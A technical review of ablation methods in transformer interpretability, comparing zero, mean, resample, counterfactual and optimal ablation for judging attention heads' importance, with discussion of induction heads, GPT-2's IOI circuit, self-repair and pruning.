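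Changing the performance measure did change how induction heads ranked against function-vector heads. When the measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, ablating induction heads generally had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in the models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier work on induction heads. That choice seems to have mattered more than the choice between zero and mean ablation.

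### Which heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small?

Huang ran the remaining test on ordinary attention heads in GPT-2 small, the model used for most of the IOI evidence. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Because the model predicted this word correctly 99.5% of the time, Huang measured the word's log-probability, which can fall even when the model still ranks it first.

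Huang's faulty code, which hooks into the model after the output projection, gave effects almost uncorrelated with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$). The two versions differed by 0.067 nats per head on average, more than twice the average effect of correctly zeroing a random head. (A fall of 0.1 nats, the unit of natural logarithms, makes the right word about 10% less likely.) In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001, and the two versions again shared no heads in their top five.

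With the hook in the right place, Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads one at a time on half the sequences and selected the five with the largest effects (heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0). On the other half, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which makes the right word about a third less likely. The average drop for random heads was 0.029 nats. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect as the selected five.

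Huang's top five heads include none of the four that Wang and colleagues list as induction heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9). In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that the likely induction heads in GPT-2 models mostly start around the middle layers. Three of Huang's five heads are in layer 0 and cannot be induction heads, because an induction head needs information that a head in an earlier layer has written. Head 0.10 does have a plausible role, since Wang and colleagues classify it as a duplicate-token head.

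Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction. The missing induction heads may be important but able to compensate for one another, so zeroing one at a time would have little effect. The high ranking of the early heads is harder to interpret. Every later layer receives a layer 0 head's output, so a missing constant there can disrupt more of the model's computation than one near the end.

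To test whether the ablation disrupts the model generally, Huang zeroed the same five heads on simple addition problems, a task on which GPT-2 small never gives the right answer. The average effect on arithmetic was 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the effect on copying, a difference of 0.139 nats. Roughly 8% of random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference between the tasks ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the share rose to about 27% ($p = 0.274$). So there is little evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for other tasks.

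However, being in an early layer doesn't explain the effect by itself. Huang also drew 1,000 control sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five, and zeroing those heads had an average effect of only 0.051 nats. Zeroing heads in layer 0 is therefore usually fairly harmless. In DistilGPT2, three of the top five heads are also in layer 0, but there the effect was much larger on copying (0.586 nats) than on arithmetic (about 0.094). This difference was clearly larger than for random heads.

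This leaves two main explanations for GPT-2 small. The five heads may do general work that both tasks need, such as marking repeated tokens, or they may write unusually large constants that later layers rely on. Neither matching the controls by layer nor testing on held-out sequences can separate these explanations, because heads in the same layer can have constants of very different sizes, and a missing constant should do much the same damage to both halves of the data. If mean ablation also had a large effect, that would point to the part of the heads' output that varies. Huang names this as a natural check but did not run it.

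### An induction feature that depends on the replacement value

The strongest apparent case of inflation is the May 2026 blog post on Gemma-2-2b, in which zero and mean ablation gave conflicting results about what drives an induction feature. The post trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 and picked the feature that responded most strongly to repeated tokens. Ablating single heads in the same layer changed the feature's activation as follows.

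| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but mean-ablating individual heads does not reduce it. The author suggests that zeroing a head has unpredictable effects because head outputs are never exactly zero during training. A simpler explanation is possible, because the feature is read at the end of the same layer, with only one MLP in between. If the feature responds to a constant that head 3 always writes, zeroing the head would lower the feature directly, without any strange behaviour in later layers.

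Mean ablation may also have been unable to detect what head 3 does. Suppose the feature's activation is $w \cdot h_3 + r$, where $h_3$ is the head's output and $r$ is everything else. Replacing $h_3$ with its average over a set of prompts can't change the average activation over those prompts, because

$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot h_3 + r] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}[h_3] + \mathbb{E}[r].$$

This holds no matter how strongly the head drives the feature, although the match would only be approximate because the real feature has a threshold and the MLP is not linear. The author took the means from the same kind of sequences used for the test, all of which ended in a repeated token. If head 3 writes "this token is a repeat" at the end of each sequence, its mean output there would contain the same signal. The feature would then stay active under mean ablation even if head 3 were its main source.

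The strength of this objection depends on how the author averaged. The code in the post stores one mean per head, not one for each token position. If the average covered all positions, the many tokens that aren't repeats would dilute the signal, and the result would count more strongly against head 3. A better test would average the head's final-position output over similar sequences with no repeated token, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

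We can't tell from the printed code whether the experiment isolated a single head. The code overwrites one entry along a separate head dimension, which would be correct before the output projection. But it attaches the hook to the whole attention module, whose output has no such dimension in standard code. The code should stop with an error if run exactly as printed, so the author must have run something different, which may or may not have contained a mistake like the one Huang found.

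Gemma 2 normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so zeroing one head also rescales the other heads' contributions, usually upwards. Mean ablation can have the same effect to a different degree.

This normalisation affects the measurements but probably doesn't explain the 57% drop. Zeroing heads 0 and 6 also lowered the feature, which suggests that they normally raise it, so strengthening them should have offset some of the loss from zeroing head 3. But the table omits half of the layer's eight heads, and those could lower the feature.

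In the same experiment, the methods agreed on a second feature, which responds to repeated phrasing and fell by about 30% when the author ablated head 6, whichever method was used. The experiment covers only one layer and synthetic sequences, its effect sizes come from a single run, and the work has one author and no peer review. The disagreement on the first feature is a good reason to check a claimed link between a head and a feature with more than one replacement value, but it doesn't show that zero ablation gave the wrong answer.

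### How much inflation is there on induction heads?

Crosbie and Shutova give the best estimate of the off-distribution effect, which is close to zero on average in two Llama-style models. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, switching between zeros and means didn't change the ranking of two kinds of head. Their 12 models include four sizes of GPT-2. The Gemma post also compares zeros and means in the same heads, but it measures one feature's activation rather than the model's performance. Bajaj and colleagues compare zeros with uniform attention, which addresses a different question.

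This is consistent with the IOI results, where zero ablation had an average loss gap 1.44 times that of mean ablation. Those results come from GPT-2 small, where average activations are often far from zero. The loss gap also reflects any change in the model's predictions, while the accuracy that Crosbie and Shutova measured misses changes that don't alter the answer. A direct test would zero-ablate and mean-ablate heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small on repeated sequences, along with Huang's five heads, and measure the loss each time.

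## Can zero ablation also hide a head's importance?

The tests so far checked whether zero ablation overstates a head's importance. It can also understate it, because the rest of the model may make up for the missing head, which researchers call self-repair. This effect works against the inflation that comes from missing constants.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit. To make sure they hadn't missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together. The average logit difference fell by only 5%, about 0.18 out of 3.56, so on this test alone the heads that write the answer would seem to matter little.

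Two changes made up for the loss. The negative name movers lowered the score of "Mary" less than usual, and one of them (10.7) began to raise it. Other heads that had contributed only slightly before the knockout became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues kept eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one (11.2) mostly copies "John", and one (9.7) attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

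The "backup" label is odd for two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so knocking out the name movers can't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7, only how later parts of the model process those outputs.

Self-repair can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without any backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The full model did much better only when they knocked out whole classes of heads in both the model and the circuit, because the model still had heads that the circuit lacked.

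All these knockouts used mean ablation. The 5% shows how much self-repair can hide, but zero ablation might give a different number.

### Direct effect and total effect

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logits, with everything else held fixed. The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can calculate this without ablating anything. For the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", it is

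$$\text{DE} = \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot h}{S},$$

where $h$ is the head's output at the last position, $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the two names, and $S$ is the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream. The total effect is the change in the logit difference after a researcher ablates the head and lets everything downstream respond.

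Here is an invented case in which the two differ. Each number is a contribution to the logit difference.

| Component | Intact model | Name mover zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0 |
| Negative name mover | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Backup name mover | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The name mover head has a direct effect of 3 on the logit difference, but zeroing it lowers the logit difference by only 1 because other heads compensate for the remaining 2. The negative head contributes 0.8 of this self-repair, and the backup head contributes 1.2.

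Only the backup head's compensation clearly hides the name mover's importance. In the intact model, 0.8 of the negative head's opposition is a response to the name mover, so the name mover's net contribution is 2.2. Ablating the name mover also removes that opposition, so the smaller fall accurately reflects the name mover's net contribution. The backup head adds its extra 1.2 only when the name mover is ablated, which makes a net contribution of 2.2 look like 1.

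*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) draws the same distinction with a toy model. One component normally outputs $u$, and a later one adds a response to it. If the later component always cancels what it receives, the final output is 0 with or without the first component. If it adds nothing when it receives $u$ and adds $u$ when it doesn't, the final output is always $u$. Ablating the first component leaves the final output unchanged in both cases, but in the second case that component was producing all of it.

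A direct effect omits everything a head does through other components. A previous-token head can therefore have a direct effect near zero and still be essential to an induction head. Comparing direct and total effects is mainly useful for late heads, because much of their effect on the prediction is direct.

### How much do models repair?

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated a whole attention or MLP layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and averaged the effect over 15 such replacements. They measured the logit of the model's top answer.

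For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is unexpected because ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after ablation.

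In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer with a direct effect of 3 would then lower the logit by only 0.9. On average, the repair was incomplete at every layer past the 13th of 32. It was most predictable at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit. These MLPs resemble the negative head in the table, so not all of the 70% is hidden importance.

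Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. Chinchilla also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads rather than whole layers in GPT-2 small and medium, Llama-7B and several Pythia models. They used resample ablation on general text and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

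The amount of repair varied a great deal, even between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the score of the right word. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect that wasn't clearly related to the change in the logit. So researchers can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

Some of the repair came from a few neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In most of the models they examined closely, the neurons that compensated most normally pushed down the right word, and pushed it down less after the ablation. These neurons differed between prompts. For one Pythia head, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

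Rushing and Nanda also note anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair. If so, self-repair is less likely to hide a head's importance in the induction studies than in the IOI work.

### Repair by layer normalisation

Some self-repair requires no later head or neuron at all. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the right word's logit as

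$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation's divisors before and after the ablation. This version applies when nothing except the normalisation comes after the head.

Suppose the correct word's logit is 15 above the average word's, and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the divisor ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, less than half the expected fall of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.05, the change is $0.75 - 0.525 = +0.225$, so removing a helpful head raises the logit.

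Zero ablation is especially prone to this. A late head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, because several components are predicting the same word. Zeroing removes that output without replacing it, whereas a resampled output restores some of the stream's length. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 100% of the selected tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. Zeroing another last-layer head in that model raised the correct word's logit on some tokens even though the head had been helping. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

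Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect averages around 30% of a head's direct effect, after capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair. In the earlier example, with a direct effect of 3 and repair of 2, the effect would be about 0.9 by the first description and at most about 0.6 by the second. Rushing and Nanda treat their estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Because of the capping, the figure may partly reflect a minority of tokens on which normalisation repaired more than the whole direct effect.

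### Do later heads react to the damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, not only after something breaks, as the term "backup" suggests. On their account, ablation only makes this activity visible. They test this by changing a head's signal gradually instead of deleting it.

Take an IOI prompt whose answer is "Mary" and a partner prompt with the names exchanged, whose answer is "John". Let $a$ be some activation on the first prompt and $a'$ its value on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, the experimenter sets the activation to

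$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose is $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the activation keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$, it favours neither name. At $\lambda = -1$, it takes the partner's value, so it favours the wrong name.

Ahmad and colleagues applied this to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. They then measured how much each later head supported the right answer in the altered model. To do so, they swapped that head's output for its output on the partner prompt and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They fitted the result, $E$, with a straight line:

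$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is the support the head gives at a dose of 0, and the coupling coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly the head's support depends on the name movers. If $\gamma$ is positive, the head passes their signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the head is a counterweight, which opposes the answer more strongly the more the name movers support it. A head that switched on only after serious damage would give a flat line with a sudden rise, whereas a counterweight should respond from the first small reduction.

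| Head | Role | Coupling $\gamma$ | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
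| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

(The roles are those given by Ahmad and colleagues. Head 11.6 isn't among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues list.)

Seven of the ten heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 didn't measurably respond, although Wang and colleagues had classed both as backups. Head 11.10's response was curved, apparently because it reads the name movers mainly through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, its response became linear.

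As the dose falls from 1 to 0, head 10.7's contribution rises by 0.89, while those of the other six heads rise by 0.36 in total. Roughly 70% of the response therefore seems to come from one negative head becoming less negative, although these figures can overlap because each includes effects that pass through other heads. The balance could differ in the original knockout, because Wang and colleagues also removed name mover 10.0, which was still active here.

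The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these seven heads. They also fit Wang and colleagues' observation that the main contributors after their knockout had already helped slightly before it. If most of the compensation comes from 10.7 cancelling less of the name movers' output, the small fall on IOI is partly accurate, because 10.7 was always cancelling some of that output.

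This evidence is limited because the half doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve could have predicted them too. The result also depends on the clean run at $\lambda = 1$. Without it, two of the later heads no longer pass the test, and a head in layer 8 starts to pass even though the name movers can't affect it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a true-or-false task, where 68 of 81 units had a reliable coupling and 52 of those 68 acted as counterweights. They acknowledge that some components elsewhere may really be inactive until an ablation.

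### Where a zero falls on this scale

Setting an activation to zero gives a dose of magnitude $2m/\Delta$, where $m$ is the midpoint between the activation's values for the two answers and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. Suppose an activation is 12 when the answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", so $m = 10$ and $\Delta = 4$. Replacing the activation with its mean, 10, gives a dose of 0 on both prompts. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −5 on the "Mary" prompt and +5 on the "John" prompt. Along this one activation, zero looks like an extreme version of "John" on both prompts.

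Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line fails beyond doses of about ±1, so it can't predict how a later head responds at ±5. They measured the doses produced by mean ablation of heads 9.6 and 9.9, but not those produced by zero ablation. Mean ablation typically gave a dose close to 0, but the dose was outside ±1 for 40% of pairs with head 9.6 and 8% of pairs with head 9.9.

The scale also has only one dimension, while a head's result vector has 64. The zero vector usually doesn't lie on the line between a head's outputs on two prompts, so no dose fully captures the effect of zeroing the head.

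### Is self-repair itself an off-distribution effect?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves after ablation, then found that part of the repair was a by-product of how ablation changes the norm of the residual stream. They think other instances of self-repair may also be accidental, because nothing in training prepares a model for these interventions.

But self-repair also appeared without zeros, under mean ablation in GPT-2 and under resampling in Chinchilla, Llama and Pythia. Resampling uses an output that the component produces on another prompt, so an unnatural value can't be the cause, although an unnatural combination with the rest of the stream, which comes from a different prompt, could be. Extreme input is also an unlikely explanation for the IOI heads in the dose experiment, since they responded while the name movers stayed between their values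 on two real prompts.

Using means or resampled outputs instead of zeros can therefore restore a missing constant and still leave a head looking unimportant. It should reduce the compensation that comes from a shrinking residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them and warn that this limit doesn't apply to deletions.

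### Which way does the error run?

Zeroing a head can cause extra damage, and the rest of the model can repair some of the loss. Suppose a name mover has a direct effect of 3, later heads that were inactive before make up for 2 of it, and losing the head's constant output does 1.5 of extra damage. The measured drop is then 3 − 2 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is close to the direct effect only because two large errors nearly cancel.

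Zero ablation probably underestimates a late head's importance overall when the head has a large direct effect, its output has a small constant component, and later heads can do the same job. Name movers are the best example, although the evidence for them comes from mean ablation. Late heads in Llama-style models may be similar, since their constant components seem to be small and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Llama-7B. Zero ablation can also underestimate the importance of a head in the last layer simply because removing the head's output shrinks the residual stream.

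Zero ablation is more likely to inflate the importance of an early head that writes a large constant and little information about the prompt. Later components then have little to restore, but every later layer loses the constant. Inflation is also more likely when a researcher zeroes everything outside a circuit, because the missing constants can add up and the ablation removes many potential backup heads.

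It is unclear whether zero ablation overstates or understates the importance of late heads in GPT-2 small. The heads may have sizeable constants, which would lead to overstatement, but the model's self-repair on IOI is strong, which would lead to understatement. Li and Janson found larger average loss gaps with zeros than with means, but this doesn't settle the question because later components could respond under every method. A head can show a larger gap under zero ablation than under mean ablation even when both understate its importance in the intact model.

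The choice of performance measure can also affect how important a head looks. If zeroing a last-layer head enlarges all the remaining logits by 5%, a logit difference of 3.5 grows by about 0.18, which offsets some of the head's lost contribution. If the gain is larger than the loss, the head looks harmful by logit difference but useful by KL divergence, because KL divergence increases when the predictions move away from the original ones.

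## Do other replacement values avoid the problem, and when is zero the right choice?

The main complaint about zero ablation is that it gives later layers input they never received in training. Li and Janson argue that nearly every other ablation does the same, because a network's activations almost determine one another.

Suppose two heads write almost the same signal along one direction. Each head's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.999. Replacing one head's output changes the typical gap between the two outputs as follows.

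| Replacement for one head | Typical gap between the heads | Multiple of the natural gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 1 |
| Its mean | 1.0 | 22 |
| Its output on another prompt | 1.4 | 32 |
| Zero | 10 | 225 |

All three replacements put the pair far outside its natural range, so being off-distribution is not an objection specific to zero. Zero is the furthest out, which may matter. Liu and Chen cite work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues in which errors in this kind of experiment grew with the distance between the original and inserted activations. But in Liu and Chen's own tests, distance poorly predicted which interventions had worked through the wrong mechanism.

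Researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they blanked out parts of an image to see which pixels a classifier used. One remedy is to sample each missing pixel from values that are plausible given the other pixels. This doesn't work inside a network, because the other activations almost determine the missing one. In the two-head example, the plausible values for one head given the other lie within about 0.1 of its original output, so the ablation would change almost nothing.

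The objection to zero ablation therefore has to be narrower, namely that zeros do some damage unrelated to the information a head carries, and another uninformative value might do less. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average loss gap was about 31% smaller with means than with zeros, but each alternative to zero has its own problems.

### Means can be atypical too

If a head's 64 result numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, its outputs typically lie about 8 from their mean, and fewer than one in 500 million falls within 4 of it. The head therefore almost never produces an output close to the mean, even though the mean is the centre of the distribution.

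This is less serious than it sounds, because each later neuron reads only one direction, and the mean along that direction is within the usual range. The mean is unusual only for computations that depend on several directions together or on the vector's length. A mean-ablated head writes a shorter vector than usual, which affects layer normalisation. Mean ablation can also leave later neurons in a combined state that never occurs naturally. For example, if a head writes +1 for singular and −1 for plural, one later neuron may respond to +1 and another to −1, but neither responds to the mean of 0.

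The mean also has to be computed from the component it replaces. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced the activations of the units most responsive to grammar with a mean pooled over all units, which lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with the choice of units.

Averaging over too few prompts is another problem. With 64 independent numbers, the average of $n$ outputs typically lies $8/\sqrt{n}$ from the true mean. That distance is 8 for one prompt (which is the same as resampling), 3.0 for seven and 0.8 for a hundred. An average over a few prompts therefore still partly reflects the names in them. This may explain why *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, found that the IOI circuit scored better as the number of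 averaged prompts grew.

### Resampling inserts real but contradictory information

The main argument for using a resampled output is that the head really produces it, but it carries information about a different prompt. This matters less when the prompts closely resemble each other. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on the greater-than task and a lot on IOI. Their greater-than prompts all share one template and differ only in the topic and the years, whereas their IOI prompts use several templates.

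The paper that tested the IOI circuit also examined a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing the information about the athlete with mean activations left the model in something like ignorance, and its accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing it with activations from other prompts removed the same knowledge, but accuracy fell to 0% because those activations pointed to a particular wrong sport.

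In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether mean ablation was ever more than a way to approximate resampling with less compute. The reply was that the two take about the same compute, and that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output. By resampling, the reader meant running the model with every possible replacement and averaging the outputs, which takes more compute. On this view, inserting the mean and inserting one random draw are both ways to approximate that average.

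Averaging the predictions over draws before computing the loss can't give a higher loss than averaging the separate losses, because KL divergence is convex in the prediction. In the earlier example of a classifier with two labels, a value from the wrong input made the KL divergence infinite, so the average loss over draws is infinite too. If a researcher averages the predictions first, the result is 50/50, and its divergence reflects only the lost information. Averaging the predictions first removes much of the harm from specific wrong answers, but it can't help if each run is incoherent.

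Resampling doesn't guarantee that a faithfulness score will identify the better circuit either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) made small and large edits to known circuits while keeping their size the same, then checked whether the more faithful versions also performed better on held-out prompts. The circuit with the higher score sometimes performed worse, whether the replacement values were resampled activations, means or zeros. Unnatural replacement values are therefore not the only reason a faithfulness score can be misleading.

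### Counterfactual prompts have to be designed

Counterfactual ablation reduces contradictions by changing as little of the prompt as possible. In the greater-than task, for example, researchers change the year a conflict began from 1889 to 1801. This changes only one token and makes almost any year in the 1800s a valid ending.

For some questions, such a pair of prompts is hard or impossible to construct. Li and Janson give several examples:

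- To study the word "not", a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word moves every later token along by one, so the output for "city" ends up at "in".
- To study the order of directions, a researcher might swap "make a left turn" and "walk forward one block", which changes the token at most positions.
- To study spelling, a researcher might misspell a word, which usually changes how many tokens it takes up.

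Counterfactual inputs are even harder to design for broader behaviours. For example, if the aim is to find the heads that keep the grammar of an ordinary web page correct, it isn't clear what a neutral version of the page would be. Even a well-made counterfactual removes only the information its designer thought to remove.

### Optimal constants may open unused routes

Optimal ablation needs no paired prompts, and by construction no other input-independent replacement gives a lower loss. For IOI circuits with 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2 small, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

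A low loss could also mean that the constants have changed how the model solves the task. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - a)$, where $s$ is 2 when the answer is "Mary" and 0 when it is "John", and $a$ is the output of a head that always writes about 10. The neuron's output is then always 0. If an ablation elsewhere disables the model's normal way of finding the answer, the best constant for this head may be 0, because the neuron would then output $s$. The circuit would perform well by using a neuron that the intact model doesn't use.

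Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to keep many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is reasonable for hard tasks but weaker for IOI, where GPT-2 small has several heads that can take over copying the name. Researchers also disagree about dormant mechanisms more generally. Liu and Chen describe how Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention on part of an activation can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is in practice.

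Li and Janson limit what the constants can do in two ways. They train each head's constant in the head's 64-dimensional result space, so it can only write in directions the head can reach. For circuits, they also use one constant per component rather than one per connection, because separate constants might give the model extra computing power. That still leaves up to 18,432 adjustable numbers across the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small.

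Li and Janson also offer indirect evidence that optimal ablation gives sensible results. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the manually identified one had a loss gap only 29% lower. Under the other three methods, automatic searches found circuits that were smaller than the manual one and had gaps 84 to 85% lower. Because people built the manual circuit from a detailed understanding of the model, Li and Janson take this as a sign that optimal ablation evaluates that circuit more fairly. But the results would look much the same if well-chosen constants could make up for whatever the manual circuit leaves out.

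The method also takes a lot of compute, because each ablated component needs its own training run. In a circuit search, the best constants change with every candidate circuit, so ACDC, which tests connections one after another, can't use the method.

### What is the circuit supposed to explain?

Miller and colleagues argue that whether the lost constants are a measurement error depends on the question. In their view, a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a correct circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zeros if a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. They recommend means if the researcher takes it as given that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one. The extra positional connection in the compiled X-Proportion model is the same kind of case.

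In the online discussion, a reader took this further and argued that every question stated clearly enough has a correct ablation, and that zero, for example, is the right value for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers agreed that this was the point they had been trying to make. They also accepted a correction from another commenter, who pointed out that "mean ablation" is incomplete without a set of prompts, and that using means over ordinary web text should also force the circuit to include the mechanism that decides on a name.

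The correction matters because zeros remove two different kinds of constant. A head's output on one prompt has three parts:

$$a(x) = \mu_{\text{all}} + (\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{all}}) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the head's average output over general text, $\mu_{\text{task}}$ is its average output over the task's prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to the current prompt. Suppose the head averages 10 on general text and 12 on IOI prompts, and outputs 13 on the current prompt. The three parts are then 10, 12 − 10 = 2, and 13 − 12 = 1.

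| Ablation | What it removes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | Only what is particular to this prompt | 1 |
| Mean over general text | That, plus what all IOI prompts have in common | 3 |
| Zero | Both, plus what the head always writes | 13 |

The signal that a name comes next belongs in the middle part, so a researcher can include it in what the circuit should explain without removing the 10 that the head writes on every text. Zeros are necessary only if the circuit should explain that 10 too. But means from general text may be unlike anything the head writes on the task, as Crosbie and Shutova's averages from English prose may have been.

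"From scratch" also depends on where the model happens to store its constants. Since the value bias $b_V$ only adds a fixed vector to the head's output, we can set it to zero and add that vector to the layer's output bias instead:

$$b_O' = b_O + W_O^h b_V, \qquad b_V' = 0$$

The rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original on every input. But zeroing the head removes $W_O^h b_V$ only from the original, so the same head can get two different importance scores. This is a weakness of zero ablation as a measure of what a head computes, because the score partly depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write down the weights. Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation give the same result for both versions.

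### When someone really does remove the head

These concerns matter little if the aim is to make the model smaller. A pruned head outputs nothing, so zero ablation reproduces the pruned model exactly and shows how much performance pruning loses before any retraining. Michel and colleagues' work on BERT belongs to this pruning tradition. Kadem and Zheng describe zeroing as a clear test of whether a model needs a head, which is accurate for pruning.

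Even here, zero isn't always the best choice. GPT-2's attention layers already have an output bias, so an engineer can delete a head and add its average output to that bias without making the model any larger. The search that reduced GPT-2 small to two heads for acronyms did something similar. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods learn the constant instead of using an average. These methods give each block an adjustable scale and offset, $\gamma A(x) + \beta$, and push $\gamma$ towards zero. When $\gamma$ reaches zero, the block outputs only $\beta$, which has been trained to keep the pruned model's loss low. This is close to optimal ablation, although these methods are meant to save computation rather than measure importance.

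So zero ablation is the right test for pruning only if you plan to delete the head without replacing its output. If replacing that output with a stored average would recover most of the lost performance, a large drop under zero ablation is a poor reason to keep the head.

### Zeros in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros for a similar practical question. It looks for heads that become active only after a model is trained to reason step by step, then tests how much the model's scores fall when those heads are turned off completely. The scores come from AIME and AMC, which are maths competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It zeroed roughly five to ten heads at a time in two models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. For comparison, it also zeroed heads linked to the original base model and heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

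| Model and heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
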